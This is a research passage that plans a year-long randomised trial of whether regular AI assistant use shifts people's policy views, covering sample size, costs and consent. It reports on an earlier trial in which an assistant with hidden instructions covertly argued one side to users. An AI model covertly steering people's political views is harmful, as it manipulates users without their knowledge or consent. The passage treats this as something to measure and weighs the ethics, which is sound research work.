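Whether a permanent floor exists matters most when people are exposed again and again. If each week of use adds an effect e, and a share r of the total remains a week later, the effect after n weeks is:

total effect = e × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As n grows, rⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches a ceiling of e / (1 − r). With a weekly effect of 0.02 SD and the retention of 0.844 from the social-media test, the ceiling is 0.02 / 0.156 = 0.13 SD. Users would reach nine-tenths of that ceiling in about 14 weeks, and further use would barely move them. If none of the effect faded, they would move 1.04 SD in a year.

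If even a small part of each effect is permanent, the total keeps growing instead of levelling off. Suppose 10% of each weekly effect never fades and the rest fades as before. After a year, the permanent part would come to 52 × 0.002 = 0.10 SD and the temporary part to about 0.12 SD. After that, the temporary part would stay the same and the permanent part would grow by 0.10 SD a year. A permanent part too small to detect after one conversation could therefore matter a good deal after several years of daily use, provided that later exposures have as much effect as the first.

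The weekly surveys in the basic-income trial put an upper limit on how fast effects could have built up. The seven estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with standard errors of no more than 0.020 SD. If the covert assistant had added 0.02 SD a week, and the effect had persisted at the rate found in the social-media test, it would have reached 0.09 SD by the seventh week, but even the highest weekly estimate has an upper confidence limit of about 0.06 SD.

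Slower accumulation is still possible. The average person in the covert group had only 1.2 conversations in which the AI argued the intended side. If each had a permanent effect of 0.028 SD, the total would match the final estimate of 0.034 SD. An initial effect of about 0.052 SD each would match it equally well if the effects halved every four weeks and the conversations were evenly spread. The weekly surveys were too imprecise to show the rise either way, and the researchers cancelled the later survey that might have distinguished permanent effects from fading ones.

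Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing whether repeated conversations sustain or compound their effects. Researchers could randomly assign people to one, four or twelve conversations on the same subject, all ending in the same week, and compare the groups six months later. If effects fade completely, the three groups should give similar answers by then. If part of each effect is permanent, the group with twelve conversations should have changed its answers the most.

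## A worked plan for a one-year study

No published trial seems to have combined repeated baseline surveys, months of randomised AI use and follow-ups long after that use ended. The trial proposed here would combine all three to test whether six months of regular use moves people's policy views towards the assistant's, and whether any movement remains six months later.

### Participants, groups and timetable

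The plan recruits adults who use assistants only occasionally, up to about once a week. Daily users have had the most exposure, but few of them would stop for six months, and giving them another assistant would change little. Occasional users are common. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,908 US users in March 2026, and 41% said they used AI occasionally. The result would apply to people who take up regular use, not to those who have relied on an assistant for years.

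Participants must agree to accept either assignment before learning which one they have. People in the AI group get a free general-purpose assistant and use it at least four days a week for whatever they like. People in the comparison group give up assistants and have blocking software on their devices. They will still encounter AI in search results and customer-service chats, so the trial compares regular use with very little use. Both groups receive the same weekly payment for keeping to their assignment, and a separate payment for each survey even if they didn't keep to the assignment.

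| Time | Survey | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before assignment | Baseline 1 | As usual, recorded |
| One month before assignment | Baseline 2 | As usual, recorded |
| Day of assignment | Baseline 3 | As usual until assignment |
| Month 3 | Short survey of a random half of each group | Regular use or none |
| Month 6 | End of exposure | Restrictions end after the survey |
| Month 9 | First follow-up | Free choice, recorded |
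| Month 12 | Second follow-up, the main outcome | No assistants for the previous four weeks, in both groups |

Researchers assign people to study groups only after the third baseline measurement, when the least committed have probably dropped out. They sort people into blocks of 20 with similar views, AI use and party affiliation, then randomise within each block, as Velez and colleagues did with 158 such blocks.

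The shared break before the last survey limits the effect of any AI use after month 6. If influence halves every four weeks, as the social-media test by Velez and colleagues suggests, the break would remove about half the influence of recent use.

### Outcomes and records

Before recruiting, the team asks the assistant about 30 policy questions many times. The team then picks four topics on which the assistant's answers consistently lean one way and people in a pilot study have no firm views. Three survey questions on each topic make a 12-question scale, scored so that a higher number is closer to the assistant's side. The only primary outcome is the average of this scale at month 12. The direction of scoring depends on the assistant's lean rather than the person's first answer, so regression to the mean does not systematically move scores toward or away from the assistant's side.

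The surveys also include:

- two policy topics on which the assistant shows no lean
- a short value inventory, with scores relative to each person's average
- attitudes to AI, and how sure people are of their policy views
- a choice about where a small donation should go
- a few factual questions about the year before the trial, as negative controls

The study platform stores every conversation with its date, model version and hidden instructions. Once a week, the team asks the assistant every survey question 20 times and saves the replies. If the developer updates the model, the team accepts the update and notes the date. The scoring stays the same, but if the assistant changes sides on a topic, the team also reports that topic separately.

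### How many people the trial needs

A trial has 80% power for an effect if it would detect a true effect of that size in four out of five repetitions. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, this requires the effect to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard error. Take two equal groups with *n* people in total who complete the trial, and an outcome with an SD of 1. If baseline answers explain a share *R*² of the variance in the outcome, then:

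standard error = 2 × √((1 − *R*²) / *n*)

Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = 4 × 2.8² × (1 − *R*²) / *d*² ≈ 31.4 × (1 − *R*²) / *d*²

| True effect | No baseline measures | Baselines explain 60% | Baselines explain 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 3,140 | 1,260 | 785 |
| 0.05 SD | 12,560 | 5,020 | 3,140 |
| 0.034 SD | 27,200 | 10,900 | 6,800 |

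The last row is the size of the hidden-persuasion effect. Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the required sample, which is why so few trials can detect effects this small. Zhao and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues both planned their trials to detect an effect of 0.30 SD, about nine times as large as the one in the last row.

The trial by Velez and colleagues shows that good baseline measures can achieve the savings in the right-hand column. Its final survey reached 1,154 people with the covert assistant and 1,412 others. Without baseline measures, the standard error would have been √(1/1,154 + 1/1,412) = 0.0397 SD. The reported standard error was 0.018 SD. Since (0.018 / 0.0397)² = 0.21, the baseline measures seem to have explained about 79% of the variance. Most of this probably came from six earlier measures of people's views on basic income, although the researchers also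 adjusted for trust in the platform and how much people used it.

The 79% figure may be slightly too high, because the outcome was the average of three standardised questions, and such an average has an SD below 1 unless people answer all three identically. If the SD was 0.9, the baselines explained 75% of the variance. Either way, without the baselines the researchers would have needed four or five times as many people for the same precision.

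A year-long trial should expect less help from its baselines, because people's true scores will change more in a year than in the eight weeks of that trial. The expected share is roughly:

*R*² = reliability of the outcome × reliability of the averaged baselines × stability²

With a reliability of 0.80 at each wave, the average of three baseline measurements has a reliability of 0.92. If stability over the year is 0.90, *R*² is 0.80 × 0.92 × 0.90² = 0.60. The plan assumes this value, so detecting an effect of 0.10 SD requires about 1,260 participants who complete the study.

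The study must assign extra people to allow for dropout. Zhao and colleagues had lost 29% of their participants by their follow-up, about five weeks after the trial began. Our three baselines should screen out many unreliable participants, but people will have a full year in which to drop out, so 30% is a sensible guess. For 1,260 people to finish, we would need to assign 1,260 / 0.70 = 1,800. A useful null result requires slightly more, as explained below, so we plan to assign 2,000, of whom 1,400 should finish.

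Weak exposure increases the required sample much more than dropout does. If assignment changes the share of people who use an assistant regularly by only 25 percentage points, a complier effect of 0.10 SD shrinks to an intention-to-treat effect of 0.025 SD. The required sample then grows 16-fold (1 / 0.25²), from 1,260 completers to about 20,000. This is the main reason for blocking and weekly payments. Even with these measures, some people will break the rules over six months. If the difference in regular use is 70 points, the planned trial can detect an intention-to-treat effect of 0.095 SD, which corresponds to a complier effect of about 0.14 SD.

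### The primary analysis

The researchers register one regression before they see any outcome:

answer at month 12 = *a* + *b* × assigned to AI + *c* × average of the three baselines + block + error

Here *b* is the intention-to-treat effect. In the registration, the team also commits to running the last survey even if the effect at month 6 is small. Velez and colleagues cancelled their last survey because of a small effect.

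To check whether the questions have kept their meaning, the team names two anchor questions per topic in the registration and tests for scalar invariance across groups and waves. Interviewers also ask 50 people from each group what they had in mind when they answered.

Uneven dropout could also distort the result. If 73% of one group and 70% of the other answered, the extra respondents could have moved the estimate by up to about 0.06 SD, based on Lee bounds, even after adjusting for baselines. The team should report these bounds whenever response rates differ, and offer 100 randomly chosen non-respondents in each group $100 each to complete a five-minute survey.

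### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

A result that is not statistically significant can mean there is no effect or the trial was too small to detect one. Researchers can use an equivalence test to distinguish the two. They set limits at the smallest effect that would matter in either direction, then test whether the data rule out effects beyond those limits. At the 5% level, they do this by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits.

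The plan sets the limits at ±0.10 SD. On a policy that splits people evenly, a shift of that size would change support by about 4 percentage points. The choice of limits is a judgement about how large a shift matters. Velez and colleagues point out that even an effect like theirs could matter in a close election, so someone worried mainly about elections should choose tighter limits and run a larger trial.

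The test can be applied to their own estimate of 0.034 SD, which has a 90% confidence interval from about 0.004 to 0.064 SD. The interval is inside ±0.10 SD, so the trial rules out an effect that large, but not one of 0.05 SD.

If the true effect is zero, an equivalence test has 80% power when the equivalence limit is 2.93 standard errors from zero, rather than 2.8. If baseline measurements explain 60% of the variance, this requires about 1,370 people to complete the study, which is why the plan calls for 2,000 recruits.

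The researchers then register how they will interpret the pattern of results across waves. In the table, "clear effect" means the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Conclusion | Month 6 | Month 12 | Meaning of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | Clear effect | Clear effect in the same direction | Estimate holds when only anchors are used |
| Temporary change | Clear effect | Within ±0.10 SD, no clear effect, and significantly smaller than at month 6 | Estimate at month 6 holds when only anchors are used |
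| Response shift | Groups differ on the scale | Groups may still differ | Difference disappears with anchors alone, and interviews show different readings |
| No effect large enough to matter | Within ±0.10 SD, no clear effect | Within ±0.10 SD, no clear effect | No sign of drift |
| Undecided | Any other pattern | Any other pattern | Any other pattern |

"Lasting" means still present six months after the exposure ended. If a lasting change is within ±0.10 SD, the team should call it real but smaller than the effect it set out to find. An effect that first appears at month 12 counts as undecided, because chance or dropout would be a more likely explanation than a delayed influence.

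"Undecided" would be a fairly common outcome. Suppose the estimate is 0.10 SD at month 6 and 0.05 SD at month 12. With 1,400 completers, the month 12 confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.12 SD, so the effect may have lasted in full or vanished. If the true effect at month 12 is 0.05 SD, the trial has about a 32% chance of detecting it and a 43% chance of showing that it is smaller than 0.10 SD. Data from month 9 add some information about whether the effect is growing or shrinking, but a team that wants to fit a decay curve should add a short survey at month 7.

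### Cost, and who would agree to take part

Paying participants $40 a week, as Zhao and colleagues did, would cost $1,040 a person over 26 weeks, or $2.1 million for both groups of 1,000. Surveys at $15 each and payments for the final four-week break would add about $400,000. These figures exclude staff and the assistant itself.

Occasional users might accept less to give up AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered people hypothetical sums to give it up for a month, frequent users wanted considerably more than infrequent ones. The median price was about $11, but the mean was at least $124.50, and 12% refused even $500. The researchers suspect that people would want more than twelve times the monthly price to give up AI for a year, so a six-month break would probably cost more than six times the monthly price.

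People who agree to stop using AI will be unusual however much the study pays them. For a two-week break, Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, found 2,895 who were willing to stop for $40 a week, and ended up with 625 participants. A six-month trial would also have to exclude people who need AI for their job, their studies or a disability. Nearly half the users surveyed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues use it for work. The people who remain may be those whose views AI was never likely to affect much.

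Keeping the AI group interested could be just as hard. Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI mental health therapists* (2026) describes a six-month trial of 1,964 Mexican women, some of whom received an AI mental-health app. Use was high in the first month and then declined. Use of a general assistant may fall less because it has more uses than a therapy app, but the plan still pays the AI group weekly to keep them using it.

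A trial that alters people's AI assistant would cost far less per person than one that takes it away. Velez and colleagues paid people $4 for each week with at least ten conversations and $2 for each weekly survey. At those rates, six months would cost $156 a person. For roughly the price of the proposed trial, researchers could enroll 15,600 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.034 SD after 30% dropout. But this trial would answer a narrower question, because both groups would be using AI.

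Recruiting 15,600 people would then become the main problem. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters to recruit 3,160 participants. At that rate, the larger trial would need about 25 million invitations, twice the number of usable addresses in their three states. Republicans were also underrepresented among their participants, making up 26% of the people invited but 16% of those randomised.

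### Consent and debriefing

The proposed trial does not require deceiving participants about the assistant, because they know whether they are using one and it has no hidden instructions to persuade them. The consent form must state that researchers will read participants' conversations and link them to survey answers. It can describe the survey as covering "social and political questions" without naming the four topics.

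A team that adds a group with a covertly slanted assistant faces a harder ethical problem. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes researchers who posted AI-written messages, without members' consent, in a forum where people ask others to challenge their views. The university stood by its approval of the study but said that the principal investigator had received a warning. The criticism was predictable, because both the public and scholars disliked deception and missing consent when they judged hypothetical experiments in Desposato's *Subjects and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments* (2018).

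As a compromise, Velez and colleagues gave their participants a general warning about persuasive information, and two university ethics boards classed the study as exempt. A warning like this seems to be the minimum. Northwestern University IRB's *Guidance for research involving deception or incomplete disclosure* forbids deceiving people about anything significant enough to affect their willingness to take part, and some people would certainly refuse to join a study in which an assistant secretly argued with them for six months.

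Debriefing is hard to time in a study of lasting change. Telling participants at month 6 that the assistant had an agenda could undo the effect the follow-ups are meant to measure. But waiting until month 12 leaves them holding views for half a year that they might reject if they knew where those views came from. One compromise is to ask participants at the start to consent to a delayed explanation, and to avoid any topic they will vote on during the year. The team could also debrief a random quarter of the group at month 6 to test whether debriefing works.

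Researchers must also consider effects on people outside the trial. *Implementing New Norms for Research with Human Participants* sets out American Political Science Association principles under which scholars should report likely effects on political processes. If a slanted assistant moved 1,000 people by 0.10 SD on an evenly split ballot measure, about 40 would change their vote. Forty votes would hardly matter in a statewide California election but could decide a town referendum.

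At the end of their trial, Akbulut and colleagues told everyone, including people who had dropped out, which condition they had been in, and let them ask for their data to be deleted. A year-long trial should do the same. If more people in one group ask for deletion, the researchers should count those requests as dropout when calculating the bounds.

### Who holds the conversation records

A study platform records only the conversations people have on it, while developers have records of far more people over far longer periods. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), for example, analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations automatically and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Outside researchers usually can't analyse such records without the cooperation of the company, which has an interest in the results of any study of its influence.

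European law may ease this constraint a little. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that vetted researchers will be able to request data for work on systemic risks, which include effects on elections and civic debate. The obligations start in January 2027. But the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and it is unsettled whether it also covers ordinary chat.

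Even generous access to company logs would not replace the proposed trial, because logs record what people typed and read but don't measure their beliefs about basic income. The most useful arrangement would be for trial participants to authorise the company to release their own records, including those from before the first baseline.

### A cheaper version on an existing panel

A team without $2.5 million could add the 12 policy questions to a panel survey that already runs several times a year, and offer a random half of the panel's members a free subscription and weekly reminders. The panel would already have a sample, baselines and years of earlier answers. If a subscription costs $20 a month, six months for 2,500 people would cost $300,000.

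| | Proposed trial | Panel with encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| People who finish | 1,400 | 5,000 |
| Difference in regular use between groups | 70 points | 25 points |
| Smallest intention-to-treat effect it can usually detect | 0.095 SD | 0.05 SD |
| Smallest complier effect it can usually detect | 0.14 SD | 0.20 SD |
| Payments for exposure | $2.1 million | $300,000 |
| Records of AI use | Full conversations | Mostly self-reports |

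The panel version is good value for someone who wants to know what would happen if a government or employer handed out subscriptions. It is less useful for measuring how AI use affects the people who take it up, despite having over three times as many participants. It also depends on a difference of 25 points, which a free subscription might not achieve when free assistants are widely available.

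Some commercial panels could improve the study's records of AI use. Augmented Returns' *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* describes ComScore data that track all browsing on the home computers of thousands of households and show when each household first visited ChatGPT. If the study added attitude questions and a randomised offer to such a panel, it would not have to rely on participants' memory of their AI use, though it would still miss use on phones and work computers.

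### Registered trials that come closest

Several research teams have registered trials of how AI affects political attitudes or well-being, but none seems to plan both months of exposure and a long follow-up.

*Estimating the Political Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Cao, 2024) registers the largest trial, with 12,000 people in Latin America split into 20 groups that receive different AI tools and news reports. The researchers will track political attitudes for "several weeks". The registration leaves the smallest detectable effect blank. If the groups are equal in size, each has 600 people, and comparing two of them could detect an effect of about 0.16 SD without baseline measures, or 0.10 SD if baselines explain 60% of the variance. Pooling groups would make smaller effects detectable, but how much smaller depends on which tools the researchers are willing to treat as alike.

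*AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (Eke et al., 2026) is an ongoing study of about 3,000 university students in Benin around the April 2026 presidential election. The researchers encourage one group of 1,000 to use a chatbot on WhatsApp, give another the same encouragement plus a fact-checking chatbot, and give the third neither. They also collect usage logs. Many of the students probably had little experience with AI, which is an advantage US trials no longer have. But the intervention lasts only about six weeks, and the registration lists just one survey before it and one at the end.

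*Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes a registered trial in France in which people either have daily personal conversations with an AI for 28 days or carry on as usual. The trial has the comparison group that the MIT trial lacked, but it measures loneliness and well-being, not political views or values.

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, an unregistered proposal, is the closest in length to the study planned here. It would follow 600 to 900 adults for six months in three groups: one with an ordinary assistant, one with an assistant instructed to present several perspectives, and one without access to the study's assistant. With 200 to 300 people per group, it could detect differences of about 0.23 to 0.28 SD before adjustment for baselines. It has only one baseline survey, its comparison group can use other assistants,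 and its last survey takes place when the exposure ends. According to the proposal, attitudes may revert afterwards. A second baseline survey and a survey six months after the exposure ends would add little to the study's cost and make it possible to test whether they do.
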